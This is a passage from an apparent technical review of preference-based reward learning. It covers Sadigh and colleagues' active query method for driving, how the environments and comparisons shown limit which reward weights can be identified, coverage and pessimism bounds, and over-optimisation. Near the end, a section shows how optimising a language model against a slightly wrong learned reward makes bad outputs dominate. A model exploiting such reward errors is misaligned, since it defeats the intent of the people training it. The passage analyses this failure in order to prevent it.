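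Sadigh and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse the greedy method can do than the best possible adaptive strategy, which plans ahead and takes every earlier answer into account. For any ε between 0 and 1, the greedy method removes on average at least 1 − ε times as much volume as that strategy if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For example, since ln 10 is about 2.3, 47 greedy questions are enough to remove on average at least 90 per cent of the volume that the best strategy removes with 20. If both ask the same number of questions, the guarantee is 63 per cent.

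The proof relies on a theory from Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, about choosing a series of steps when the result of each step becomes known before the next. They showed that greedy choice does well whenever no step is expected to do harm and the expected benefit of any given step does not grow as more results come in. They call the second condition, a form of diminishing returns, adaptive submodularity.

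Volume removal meets the first condition because an answer only ever multiplies probabilities by numbers between 0 and 1, so volume can't grow. For the second, take one fixed query and let m_A be the volume that would remain after the answer "A", and m_B the volume that would remain after "B". Under the logistic model these two add up to the current volume. "A" has probability m_A/(m_A + m_B) and removes m_B, while "B" has probability m_B/(m_A + m_B) and removes m_A. The expected removal is therefore

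2 m_A m_B / (m_A + m_B).

This expression gets smaller whenever m_A or m_B gets smaller. Answers to other queries can only shrink m_A and m_B, so the same query is expected to remove less if it is asked later. In the example, the expected removal for the query with φ = (−1, 1) is 0.50 if it is asked first, 0.31 if it is asked after the answer "A" to the original query, and 0.18 if it is asked after the answer "B".

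The bound follows from diminishing returns, meaning that a question never becomes more valuable by being asked later. Suppose the best strategy removes a volume V with k questions, and the greedy method has removed less than V so far. Running the best strategy from this point would close the gap, on average, in k questions. At least one question available now must therefore close at least 1/k of the gap on average, because otherwise k questions couldn't close all of it. The greedy method picks the best available question, so it closes at least that much too. After n questions, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ⁿV, which is no more than e^(−n/k)V. Setting n = k ln(1/ε) makes this last bound equal to εV.

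In theory, the method should choose the query with the highest expected removal, but the program maximises the smaller of the two possible removals. If p is the average chance of "A", the expected removal is 2p(1 − p) as a share of the current volume, and the smaller removal is the lesser of p and 1 − p. Both rise as p approaches one half, so they rank all queries in the same order and lead to the same choice.

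That argument needs the two removals to add up to 1, and with the function min(1, exp(I w·φ)) they don't. For the original query in the example, "A" would remove 0.16 and "B" 0.46. So the theorem covers a version of the algorithm with the logistic update, while the actual algorithm uses the faster substitute. If the program also scores queries with the substitute, it can rank them differently. For example, two identical trajectories tie for the highest score under the logistic function but remove nothing under the substitute. In their version of the theorem for batches of questions, Bıyık and Sadigh state that they ignore the error from this approximation.

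The theorem also doesn't account for errors from sampling or from getting stuck on a local peak. Golovin and Krause's guarantee weakens gradually when the choices are imperfect. If every question is at least half as good as the best one available, the method needs twice as many questions for the same guarantee. If every question removes at most some small amount δ less volume than the best one would, the guarantee falls by at most δ per question. A larger sample reduces the sampling error predictably. Local peaks are harder to deal with because nobody has shown how much worse than the best question the optimiser's choice may be, so their effect on the guarantee can't be calculated. Golovin and Krause also assume a finite set of choices, whereas steering and braking vary continuously.

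The model treats the errors in a person's answers as independent, so asking a similar question again provides new evidence. Golovin and Krause distinguish this from persistent noise, where repeating a question always brings the same answer. A passenger who misjudges how close the van came is likely to misjudge it again in a nearly identical clip. If the optimiser keeps choosing similar questions, the program may treat one repeated mistake as several independent pieces of evidence.

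The theorem in the 2017 paper is weaker than the abstract's description of it as a bound on the number of iterations required to converge. It compares how much volume two strategies have removed, but learning depends on how much remains. Under the logistic model no question can be expected to remove more than half of the remaining volume, so the best conceivable strategy would leave about 0.1 per cent after ten questions. The theorem guarantees that 24 greedy questions will remove 90 per cent of what that strategy removes. About 10 per cent of the volume could therefore remain, which is more than perfect halving would leave after four questions. The greedy method would need 70 questions to guarantee that no more than 0.2 per cent remains, though in practice it may do far better than this worst case.

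Volume is also an imperfect measure of what a passenger would notice. Two different lists of weights can make the car drive in exactly the same way, so some of the remaining volume may be harmless. *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019) uses a related objective that tracks belief over paths instead of over all weights. This objective still has the diminishing returns that the greedy guarantee requires.

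The guarantee is relative to the best that any strategy could do with the same feasible set F, which may limit what can be learned. Suppose the simulator contains only a narrow tunnel in which the car can't leave its lane. Every pair of drives then has the same number of drifts, so the first entry of φ is always zero. The method can learn from the passenger's answers how much they mind hard braking, but not whether they like or dislike drifting. No adaptive strategy could learn this either, so the greedy method could match the best one and still not determine whether the car should stay in its lane on an open road.

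## What the 2017 experiments showed

The guarantee doesn't cover how fast the method learns in practice, so Sadigh and colleagues tested it on simulated driving with a simulated user whose weights they knew, and then with real people. With the simulated user, the program learned the weights faster when it constructed its own questions. Neither experiment was designed to test whether a reward function learned in one environment still works in another.

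### A simulated driver

The simulation had two cars, and each trajectory lasted five time steps. The program learned the reward function of one car, built on five features:

- closeness to the edge of the road, which grows smoothly as the distance d to the edge shrinks, in proportion to exp(−c·d²) for a constant c
- closeness to the lane boundaries, built in the same way
- speed, measured as the squared gap between the car's speed and the speed limit
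- heading, meaning how well the car points along the road
- closeness to the other car, a bell-shaped penalty zone stretched along that car's direction of travel

The simulated user had a hidden list of five weights, w_true, and used it to judge every pair. After each answer, Sadigh and colleagues measured how close the program had come with

m = E[ w·w_true / (|w| |w_true|) ].

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between a candidate list w and the true one. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. E averages this cosine over the program's current distribution. Before the first question, m is 0 because every list in the unit ball has an equally likely opposite. The measure ignores the length of w, which reflects how consistently the user answers.

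In the earlier example with four candidates, suppose the passenger's true weights are (−0.8, −0.6). The cosines for the four lists, in the order of the table, are 1, 0.96, 0.6 and 0.8. Their average is 0.84 before the first question and 0.88 after the answer "A". (It doesn't start at 0 here because all four candidates already dislike drifting, hard braking or both.)

Sadigh and colleagues compared the full method with two reduced versions. The "non-active" version picked a scenario at random, drew two weight lists from the current distribution, and showed the user the best drive under each list. This is a fairly strong baseline because both drives are sensible by some plausible standard, and the questions still improve as the distribution narrows, much as in the simpler strategy of Wilson and colleagues. The "non-synthesis" version looked for the question that would remove the most volume,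 but only within a sampled set of ready-made questions.

The full method got significantly closer to the true weights than either the non-active version (paired t-test, t(1999) = 122.379, p < 0.0001) or the non-synthesis version (t(1999) = 35.39, p < 0.0001). After 200 questions, the distribution had settled close to the true weights.

These t values are so large partly because there were so many measurements. A t value is the average difference divided by its standard error, and 1,999 degrees of freedom mean 2,000 pairs. Dividing the t values by the square root of 2,000 gives average differences of about 2.7 and 0.8 standard deviations. The pairs may have come from ten runs of 200 questions, with one measurement after each question. If so, they are far from independent, since m after question 51 is nearly the same as m after question 50. If each run counted only once, the advantage of active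 selection would still be convincing, but the advantage of synthesis would be much less certain.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of choosing the scenario from the effect of choosing the trajectories. The non-active version optimised neither, and no version optimised the two trajectories within a scenario it hadn't chosen. So the simulation shows that the choice of questions affects what the program learns, but not how much of the benefit came from rearranging the traffic.

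### Questions that no car could drive

In a further test, Sadigh and colleagues let the programs choose the feature difference φ directly, without finding two trajectories that would produce it. The simulated user could still answer, because the answer depends only on w_true·φ. The programs generally learned better than with real trajectories. Choosing questions actively still helped, but synthesizing them no longer helped, because searching a sampled set worked just as well.

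The size of the search explains this. A feature difference consists of five numbers, while a real question, counted as in the earlier example but with only five time steps, consists of 38. A grid with ten values for each number would have 100,000 points in the first case and 10³⁸ in the second. A sample can cover the smaller space reasonably well, but not the larger one. Searching a sample also can't get stuck on a local peak, because the program scores every question in the sample and takes the best. Synthesis is therefore a way to handle the dynamics. Where a designer can list a good range of feasible questions in advance, synthesis may not be worth the computing time.

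This test also gives some support to the warning about training environments. The hidden weights stayed the same, and learning improved once the program's comparisons were no longer limited to what cars in this simulator could do. Some of that improvement may have come from an easier search, though, rather than from comparisons that the simulator could not produce.

### From close weights to good driving

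A passenger experiences the driving, not the weights, so a high m is useful only if it leads to good trajectories. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) showed in *Do we use the Right Measure?* that a high m may not do so. They measured regret, which is the return lost by following the learned weights instead of the true ones, with return calculated using the true weights.

In one of their examples, a robot travels to a goal along curved paths, and the user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, with weights (0.5, 0.5). Two estimates of these weights, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), both have a cosine of 0.98 with the true weights. For one goal, the first estimate has a regret of 0.08 and the second 0.52. For a different goal, the first has a regret of 0.17 and the second has none. Which estimate is better therefore depends on the goal, even though m is the same for both.

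Wilde and Alonso-Mora also proved that the regret has no upper limit at any cosine below 1. For example, suppose the true weights of the passenger from the earlier sections are −0.8 on drifts and −0.6 on hard brakes, and the program has learned −0.6 and −0.8, for a cosine of 0.96. On a road where the car must either drift once or brake hard once, it drifts, and the regret is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the same choice comes up ten times, the regret is 2. On a road where avoiding one hard brake takes two drifts, the car brakes, as the passenger would want, and the regret is 0.

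More generally, let w′ be the learned weights and D the features of the truly best trajectory minus those of the one the car picks. The car picks its trajectory because w′·D is zero or negative, so

regret = w_true·D ≤ (w_true − w′)·D.

The regret therefore can't exceed the size of the error in the weights multiplied by the size of D. The error depends on how well the program has learned, and the size of D depends on which trajectories the environment makes possible. m contains no information about the size of D.

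It is harder to say how often this matters in practice. Wilde and Alonso-Mora used a version of the same driving simulation with four features, generated 100 random weight lists at a time, and treated each list as an estimate of the others. They compared the cosine with the share of the best possible return that the estimate achieved. Across 1,000 combinations of a user and a driving task, the correlation averaged 0.45 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. But most random lists are poor estimates, and the correlation could be stronger among the accurate estimates that 200 well-chosen questions produce.

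They also checked whether an estimate that did well in one driving task did well in others. The average correlation was 0.48, which they call weak. The rank correlation, which measures only whether the estimates come in the same order, was 0.76, so the better estimates in one task were usually among the better ones in others. But it fell as low as −0.07 for some combinations of tasks, and someone who tests a reward function in a single task can't tell whether that task belongs to one of those combinations.

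The simulated user also made the task easier because its preferences were a weighted sum of exactly the five features the program had, with the same weights in every scenario. The program therefore started with the correct form of the reward function and had to learn only the weights. A real passenger may care about something that none of the five features measures, such as being able to see past a lorry. The learned weights would then depend on the mix of training questions, as in the fog example. This problem could not arise in the simulation, so the method's success there is no evidence that it can handle the problem.

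### Ten questions to a person

Sadigh and colleagues also tested whether real people could use the program to arrive at a reasonable reward function. They didn't repeat the comparison with other methods. The program started from a reference distribution over the weights instead of the uniform prior, and adjusted it using only ten answers from each participant. By comparison, Bıyık and Sadigh later reported that 70 questions were enough for safe and sensible driving in one scenario, with the speed fixed and only the steering left to optimise.

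Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so the participants judged the learned weights by rating the driving they produced on a seven-point scale. They compared trajectories optimised for three lists of weights: the average of the learned distribution, a slightly altered version of it, and a heavily altered one. The heavily altered list was a basic check that the learned weights were better than very different ones, and the slightly altered list was a harder test of whether they were better than similar weights. The participants preferred the driving that came from the learned weights.

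The study did not collect a rating for the reference distribution itself. If that distribution already described sensible driving, its average might have been rated higher than the altered versions before anyone answered a question. The ratings are therefore evidence that the final weights were reasonable, but much weaker evidence that the ten answers made them reasonable.

Most participants also ended up with very similar weights. Sadigh and colleagues concluded that they had not yet shown that people could use the method to personalise a car, and blamed their limited features and simulator. Another possible cause is that every participant's estimate started from the same distribution, which ten answers may not move far.

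Later studies mostly support the original explanation. Biyik and colleagues asked ten people 150 questions each about the simulated driving, and the learned weights were still close together. Two people differed slightly on collision avoidance, which may reflect a more aggressive style. In a simulated throwing task, the same ten people fell into four groups, depending on the target they preferred. So the approach can detect differences between people when a task allows for different preferences. Katz, Maleki and colleagues found in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* that adding a learned feature improved predictions for 14 of 15 drivers, so the features were also part of the problem.

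*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes another driving study with a similar rating test. Most users rated driving based on the learned weights high, altered versions low, and driving based on random weights lowest. The learned weights were again very close to one another, because only a very small part of the space of possible reward functions produces legal driving. A good rating in such a test may mean only that the program has learned to stay on the road and avoid the other car, which nearly everyone wants.

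### How much error a scenario can tolerate

An autonomous car can also use a reward function to predict what another driver will do. In *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019) examined how wrong such a prediction can be before the cars collide. Their model of the human driver was again a weighted sum of five features, but they learned its weights from demonstrations and then used comparisons to estimate the model's error.

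The autonomous car plans its route assuming that the human driver will maximise the learned reward function. Suppose the learned return differs from the driver's true return by less than δ for every trajectory. For example, the learned returns might be 1.00 for staying in lane and 0.85 for swerving. If δ is 0.1, the true returns could be 0.91 and 0.94, and the driver would swerve. In general, the driver might choose any trajectory whose learned return is less than 2δ below the best return, because the error can lower the best by almost δ and raise the other by almost δ. The program searches these trajectories for the one that is worst for the autonomous car.

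The 2017 experiments tested an autonomous car in two scenarios, changing lanes and crossing an intersection. In both, the car completed its manoeuvre safely if the human driver followed the learned reward function exactly. A collision became possible at an error of 0.11 during the lane change, and at less than a quarter of that, 0.025, at the intersection.

To find out how large the error was, the researchers collected answers to 100 comparisons. If the model rates trajectory B higher than A by 0.05 and the person prefers A, the errors on the two trajectories must together amount to more than 0.05. If the person prefers B, they must amount to less than 0.05. The program sorts the answers by the size of the predicted gap and finds the distribution of errors that makes all the answers together most likely.

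From this distribution, the researchers chose a limit of 0.1, which is just small enough for the lane change but four times too large for the intersection. Someone who had checked the model only on lane changes could have called it safe, but even that conclusion would have been doubtful. The researchers give 0.74 as the confidence level for the limit, but the symbol they use is the one they had defined as the tolerated error. If 0.74 is the confidence level, which is the more favourable reading, about a quarter of the differences between errors would still be too large.

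The collision thresholds may be too strict. The calculation allows the driver's true reward function to be anything within δ of the learned one, including functions that no real driver has. It also assumes that the autonomous car keeps to its original plan, but the paper's controller makes a new plan after every step.

A more serious weakness of the error estimate is that it treats the errors on all trajectories as independent draws from a single distribution, as if the model were equally reliable everywhere. A model of a driver could easily be accurate on an open road and poor at intersections, and pooling the answers would hide this. The estimate also assumes that every answer correctly reports the driver's reward function, so it counts mistakes in answering as errors in the model. The answers show which driving a person prefers, but the autonomous car has to predict how that person will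 drive. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that the two can differ and accept preferences as a reasonable estimate of behavior. The simulator study by Basu and colleagues gives reason to doubt that estimate.

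## Why the learned reward depends on the environments and trajectories seen

The abstract of the 2017 paper gives the warning about training environments in a single sentence. The reason for it lies in the preference model. In the logistic model that Sadigh and colleagues used, the probability of an answer depends on the weights only through w·φ. Suppose that a list of changes to the weights, u, satisfies u·φ = 0 for every query the person has answered. Then

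(w + u)·φ = w·φ + u·φ = w·φ,

so w and w + u give every answer the same probability. Asking the same queries a million more times can't make one of them more likely than the other. Maximum likelihood has no way to choose between them, and a Bayesian program keeps whatever odds it started with. In geometric terms, u is at right angles to every feature difference the person has seen, and the likelihood is constant along it.

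The environment limits which feature differences are possible, and the choice of trajectories determines which ones the person sees. To work out all the weights, the program needs as many feature differences as there are features, none of them a combination of the others. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) calls this the usual full-rank condition. It also studies a model in which a person's objectives can conflict. In that model, k features require at least k(k+1)/2 distinct differences, so the five features in the 2017 simulation would require at least 15 instead of 5.

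In the directions that no query tests, the program relies on its starting assumptions. With the uniform prior on the unit ball, every candidate w has an equally likely mirror image with the untested part reversed, so that part averages zero. A program that acts on the average weights then behaves as if the passenger didn't care about that part. Akrour and colleagues' early method similarly gave zero weight to anything the robot had never visited.

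### Features that never vary

The narrow tunnel from the discussion of the 2017 guarantee is one example. More drives through it won't help the program learn how drifting affects the reward. For that, it needs a road where the car can leave its lane, and a pair of drives that differ in how much the car drifts.

A feature can also drop out of every comparison even if it varies a great deal across the data. The 2017 method shows both drives in the same scenario, so fog, time of day and the number of cars at the start are equal in both and cancel. This does no harm if the car only has to choose how to drive in the weather it finds, but the car can't learn from the answers whether the passenger would rather set off now in fog or wait an hour for clear skies. *ResponseRank* (2025) raises a similar problem for language models. If people only compare texts within one domain, such as poems with poems,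 their answers aren't a sound basis for comparing texts across domains.

### Features that move together

Suppose an electric car chooses routes for a passenger using two features, minutes and units of energy. In the training town every street is flat and each minute of driving uses one unit. If trip A takes t minutes more than trip B, it also uses t more units, so φ = (t, t) and

w·φ = t × (weight on minutes + weight on energy).

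The answers can therefore determine only the sum of the two weights. A passenger with weights (−0.8, −0.2) mostly minds the time, and one with (−0.2, −0.8) mostly minds the energy, but both sums are −1. Both passengers pick a trip that is one minute shorter with probability 0.73, so the two pairs of weights fit any set of answers from this town equally well. So does every other pair on the line between (−1, 0) and (0, −1), including (−1, 0) itself, which describes a passenger who doesn't care about energy at all.

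Now the car moves to a hilly town. Route X goes over the hill and takes 10 minutes and 30 units. Route Y goes around it and takes 20 minutes and 15 units.

| Weights (minutes, energy) | Return of X | Return of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.8, −0.2) | −8 − 6 = −14 | −16 − 3 = −19 | X |
| (−0.2, −0.8) | −2 − 24 = −26 | −4 − 12 = −16 | Y |

If the program has chosen the wrong list, the regret is 5 for the passenger who cares about time and 10 for the one who cares about energy. In the flat town, it was zero for both.

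One comparison of X with Y is nearly enough to tell which list of weights is right. The feature difference is (−10, 15), so w·φ is 5 for the passenger who minds time and −10 for the one who minds energy. If the two lists were equally likely beforehand, the answer "Y" makes the second about 150 times as likely as the first, and the answer "X" makes the first about 22,000 times as likely as the second. On flat streets, even a thousand more comparisons would have left the two lists equally likely.

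That single answer doesn't reveal the exact weights. The remaining candidates have the form (−a, −(1 − a)), with a between 0 and 1. Then w·φ = 25a − 15, which is positive when a is above 0.6. An answer of "X" therefore leaves roughly the candidates with a between 0.6 and 1. All of them give X the higher reward, so telling them apart requires a different pair of routes.

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated. Wind or traffic lights would make some flat trips use slightly more energy per minute than others, and the program can learn how much the passenger cares about time relative to energy only from those small differences. The information in an answer grows with the square of the difference, as long as the choices are about equally close. If the differences are a tenth as large, the program needs about a hundred times as many answers. More data from the same town can therefore slowly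 separate features unless they are perfectly correlated.

### Features missing from the model

A missing feature causes a different failure, in which the answers can appear to determine the weights precisely and still be misleading. Suppose a passenger always gives drifting a weight of −0.8, but gives a hard brake −0.4 on a clear day and −1.2 in fog, when a driver behind might not see the car slow down. The program has no feature that combines fog with braking. It has already learned the weight on drifting, and it presents many times a pair of trajectories in which A has one fewer drift and one more hard brake than B.

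The passenger chooses A 60 per cent of the time in clear weather and 40 per cent of the time in fog. If nine queries in ten are clear, the passenger chooses A 58 per cent of the time overall, and the program learns a weight of −0.48 on hard braking. If nine in ten are foggy, it learns −1.12. Only the mix of weather in the training data differs between the two cases. More answers from the same mixture make the estimate more precise without making it right for either kind of weather. The program needs the missing feature, and it also needs comparisons in both clear weather and fog to learn its weight.

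### Predicting answers without knowing the weights

Testing the learned weights on fresh comparisons can fail to detect these problems. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows why by distinguishing between predicting a person's answers and recovering the weights behind them. When people make no mistakes, a program can efficiently learn to predict answers to new questions of the same kind, whatever that kind is. The number of answers it needs grows in proportion to the number of features.

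It can be impossible to recover the weights from the same data. Their proof assumes that nobody dislikes any feature and considers pairs in which one option has more of everything. Everyone picks that option, so the answers contain no information about the weights. The flat town is an example with the signs reversed, since the shorter trip also uses less energy. A program could predict every answer there and still have no basis for choosing a route over a hill. High accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training environment is therefore not evidence that the weights will transfer.

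Ge and colleagues also prove that a program can recover the weights efficiently if it chooses the questions. If the answers contain no errors, it can repeatedly halve the range of possible weights. In the route example, six well-chosen comparisons would narrow a to an interval less than 0.02 wide. But the proof assumes that the program can construct options with practically any features. A car confined to flat streets can't produce such options, however well it chooses its queries. The feasible set F limits the 2017 method in the same way.

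Under the logistic model, a person's mistakes help determine the weights. Suppose the training data also include winter drives, when the heater raises energy use to two units per minute. For trips that differ by one minute, the gap in return is 1.2 for the passenger who minds time and 1.8 for the one who minds energy. The first chooses the shorter trip 77 per cent of the time and the second 86 per cent, so enough winter answers will distinguish the two passengers. With winter answers alone, other lists of weights would fit equally well, but the two seasons together determine both weights.

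This depends heavily on the preference model. A passenger who never made mistakes would always choose the shorter trip in both seasons and reveal nothing. A passenger who minds time but compares trips one and a half times as carefully in winter would also choose the shorter trip 86 per cent of the time, and the program would conclude that they mind energy. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this problem. If the attention a person pays can vary from pair to pair, any reward function that ranks each pair the way the person usually does can explain the answers. If people may also lean towards one option by default, any reward function can explain the answers. A larger model or more answers of the same kind can't fix this on their own.

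The proof allows attention and defaults to vary arbitrarily from pair to pair, and real people are surely more regular than that. Still, it is a reason to prefer questions with a real trade-off, such as X against Y, because differences in attention alone can't reverse which of those routes the passenger usually picks.

### What unlimited answers could settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what a program could learn from an unlimited number of answers. They let the reward function assign any number to each transition (a state, an action and the next state), without assuming a list of features. A reward function is partially identifiable if perfect data narrow it down to a set of candidates but not to a single one.

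The most favourable case considered allows comparisons between any two trajectory segments that can occur in the environment, including segments of different lengths, and assumes that the answers follow the logistic model exactly. The answers then determine the reward of every transition possible in that environment, but they don't constrain the reward of impossible transitions at all. For example, if no training street climbs a hill, the comparisons provide no information about the reward for climbing one.

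Comparing only complete trajectories from the starting states leaves another ambiguity, called potential shaping. For example, without discounting, the reward could include a bonus whenever the car enters a district and an equal penalty whenever it leaves. Along any route, the bonuses and penalties cancel except at the ends, so the comparisons can't reveal them. This ambiguity is harmless because potential shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal in any environment.

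Answers without errors give less information because they depend only on the order of the returns, not the gaps between them. Suppose the passenger prefers a 10-minute trip to a 20-minute one, and a 20-minute trip to an hour in a traffic jam. The car can't determine from this order alone whether to take a road that always takes 20 minutes or one that usually takes 10 but occasionally takes an hour.

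Skalse and colleagues also prove that when a reward function is learned under one set of dynamics and used under another, some kinds of data leave it practically unconstrained wherever the dynamics differ. Suppose a turn leads to a dry road 90 per cent of the time and a wet one 10 per cent of the time, and the data determine only that the average reward for taking it is −1. The rewards could be 0 for dry and −10 for wet, or −2 for dry and +8 for wet. If the road is later wet half the time, the average is −5 under the first pair and +3 under the second. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result and concludes that such data are too ambiguous to guarantee transfer.

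The theorem applies to data that can be computed from the expected returns of actions, including many kinds of demonstration. It doesn't apply to the ideal comparisons described above, since people could compare a drive on the wet road directly with one on the dry road. In this respect comparisons are a better source than demonstrations. But the 2017 method falls far short of the ideal because its clips all have the same length and the clips in each query share a scenario. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of restricting trajectory lengths to future work.

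A linear reward function scores transitions by their features, so it can score transitions that never occurred in training. That is how a program could learn about hills from summer and winter drives on flat roads. But its predictions for hills are only as good as the assumption that minutes and energy are all that matter there.

### How different the environments need to be

Researchers have studied the benefit of using several environments most closely for learning rewards from demonstrations rather than comparisons. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for recovering a reward function, up to a constant, from the behavior of experts who share it but act under different dynamics. This requires at least two experts whose environments differ enough.

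*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how much the training environments differ using principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional spaces. In each environment, a whole space of reward functions can explain the expert's behaviour equally well. The larger the second principal angle between these spaces, the better the recovered reward transfers to a new environment.

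The angle matters for comparisons as well. From summer answers, the program estimates the sum of the two weights, and from winter answers, it estimates the weight on minutes plus twice the weight on energy. Subtracting the first estimate from the second gives the weight on energy, so if each estimate is off by at most 0.01, the result is off by at most 0.02. In a mild winter with 1.1 units of energy per minute, the program has to divide the difference by 0.1, so the same errors could put the weight off by 0.2.

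*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises theorems which guarantee that a reward learned in one environment works in another if the two are very similar. For example, someone who will only ever drive in flat towns can safely train in one. The theorems also show that large differences between the training environments let the learned reward transfer broadly. They cover experts whose behaviour fits an assumed model, so they support the same conclusions for comparisons only by analogy.

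### Coverage and pessimism

These results describe what unlimited data can settle. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a finite number of answers, n, assuming a linear reward function with d known features and answers that follow the logistic model. Write e for the error in the maximum-likelihood weights. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

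average of (e·φ)² over the n queries ≤ constant × (d + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The left-hand side measures the error in the program's estimates of the differences in return between the trajectories in the training comparisons. This error shrinks steadily as n grows, even if every comparison comes from the flat town, because it doesn't include errors at right angles to the training comparisons.

To find out what this means for driving, take the bound from the discussion of Wilde and Alonso-Mora's work. The regret is at most the size of e·D, where D is the feature difference between the best trajectory and the one the car picks. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the queries, a matrix that records how much the feature differences vary in each direction. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

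|e·D| ≤ √(eᵀΣe) × √(DᵀΣ⁻¹D).

The square of the first factor is the average that Zhu and colleagues bound. The second factor measures coverage, or how well the training comparisons represent the difference that matters now. If a share p of the queries compares X with Y and the rest are on flat streets, this factor is 1/√p for the choice between X and Y. It equals 10 if one query in a hundred is about the hill, and it is unbounded if none is.

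Coverage of the best trajectory isn't enough for a program that simply trusts its best-fitting weights. Zhu and colleagues prove this with four actions and three features:

| Action | Features | True return |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), so a₄ is best. All but one of the n queries compare a₁ with a₂, and the remaining one compares a₂ with a₃. The person mistakenly picks a₂ in that one query with probability 0.27. When that happens, the best-fitting weight on the first feature is positive, and the program usually chooses a₁ or a₂, with a regret of at least 1. The expected regret therefore stays above 0.1 however large n becomes.

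A pessimistic program avoids this. It keeps all the weights that fit the answers reasonably well, scores each action by its lowest reward relative to a reference action under any of those weights, and picks the action with the highest score. With a₃ as the reference, a₁ and a₂ score badly because the first feature's weight is so uncertain. The reward of a₄ relative to a₃ can be estimated accurately, although no query included a₄, because a₄ differs from a₃ exactly as a₁ differs from a₂. The program's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The example is somewhat artificial, since the number of a₂–a₃ queries stays at one while the number of other queries grows. If a₂–a₃ queries made up a fixed share of the data, choosing by the ordinary estimate would eventually work too.

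In the hilly town, Zhu and colleagues' rule of thumb would make a common training trip the reference, say one that takes 20 minutes and 20 units of energy. Route Y takes just as long and uses less energy, so it scores at least as well as the reference under every candidate reward. Route X is 10 minutes quicker but uses 10 more units, so it scores much worse under some candidates. The pessimistic program therefore picks Y. For a passenger who minds time, Y still scores 5 lower than X, so pessimism limits the damage from missing data but can't replace asking about the hill.

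Neural networks and other nonlinear reward functions are harder to analyse. The error bound that Zhu and colleagues give for them contains a term that doesn't vanish as n grows. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a much more general class of reward functions, a pessimistic method can perform nearly as well as any target policy if the stored trajectories cover that policy. It also proves that covering only the policy's individual steps isn't enough.

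For example, in a two-step drive, a car either overtakes or stays behind, then drives either fast or slowly. The training data compare only "overtake, then slow" with "stay behind, then fast". All four actions appear in the data, but the answers depend only on the difference between the reward for overtaking and the reward for driving fast. If both rewards are 1, "overtake, then fast" has the highest return, and if both are −1, it has the lowest, yet the expected answers are the same in both cases. A program that observed the reward after each step could distinguish the two cases.

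As trajectories get longer, covering whole trajectories can quickly become much harder than covering individual steps. If the training policy takes the best action half the time at each of ten steps, it produces the best trajectory on average only once in 1,024 attempts. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes from Zhan and colleagues' lower bound that learning from stored comparisons is strictly harder than learning from stored rewards. A good list of features makes the coverage requirement much milder, because five varied feature differences can determine five weights no matter how long the trajectories are.

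### Small errors and large regret

Optimisation makes poor coverage more dangerous, because it moves the machine towards whatever the learned reward function overrates. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from language models. A model writes good texts 99 per cent of the time and bad ones 1 per cent of the time. The true reward is 0 for good texts and −1 for bad ones, but the learned reward is mistakenly +1 for the bad ones. (The percentages and the +1 are example values for the paper's general formula.) Averaged over the texts the model typically writes, the squared error is only 0.04.

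Training multiplies the probability of each text by exp(β × learned reward) and rescales, where β sets how strongly training favours texts with high learned reward. At β = 5, 60 per cent of the texts are bad, and at β = 10, 99.6 per cent are. The reward function looked accurate only because the original model rarely wrote the texts that the function scored wrongly.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound that separates the two influences:

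regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × variance of the error on the labelled sample.

The coverage factor is the largest ratio between how often an optimised model would produce a text and how often that text appears in the labelling distribution. The maximum covers models optimised for the learned reward, the true reward and every mixture of the two. The regret here includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the bound assumes that training ends exactly at the reweighted distribution described above.

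In their example, the number of labels needed depends heavily on which texts are labelled. If the bad texts come in 1,000 kinds, then with probability 0.95, at least 73 per cent of the optimised model's output at β = 10 would still be bad after about 187,000 labels on the original model's output. About 20,000 labels would be enough if the researchers sampled texts that an optimised model might plausibly produce. The example is deliberately harsh, because each label corrects only one kind of text. If all the bad texts shared a recognisable feature, a few labels could correct them all.

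Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a given training distribution, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error above zero, there are realistic training distributions under which the optimised policy can still have high regret. Penalising departures from an earlier policy, as trainers of language models do, doesn't remove the problem in general. A low error is therefore reassuring only if we also know how well the training data cover the optimised policy's behaviour.

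### When the ambiguity is harmless

A program still does not need to find every weight. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that questions separating weights that produce the same behaviour waste a person's time. They propose learning the reward function only up to behavioural equivalence. If a feature matters in very few of the trajectories the machine will encounter, the program should ask few questions about its weight.

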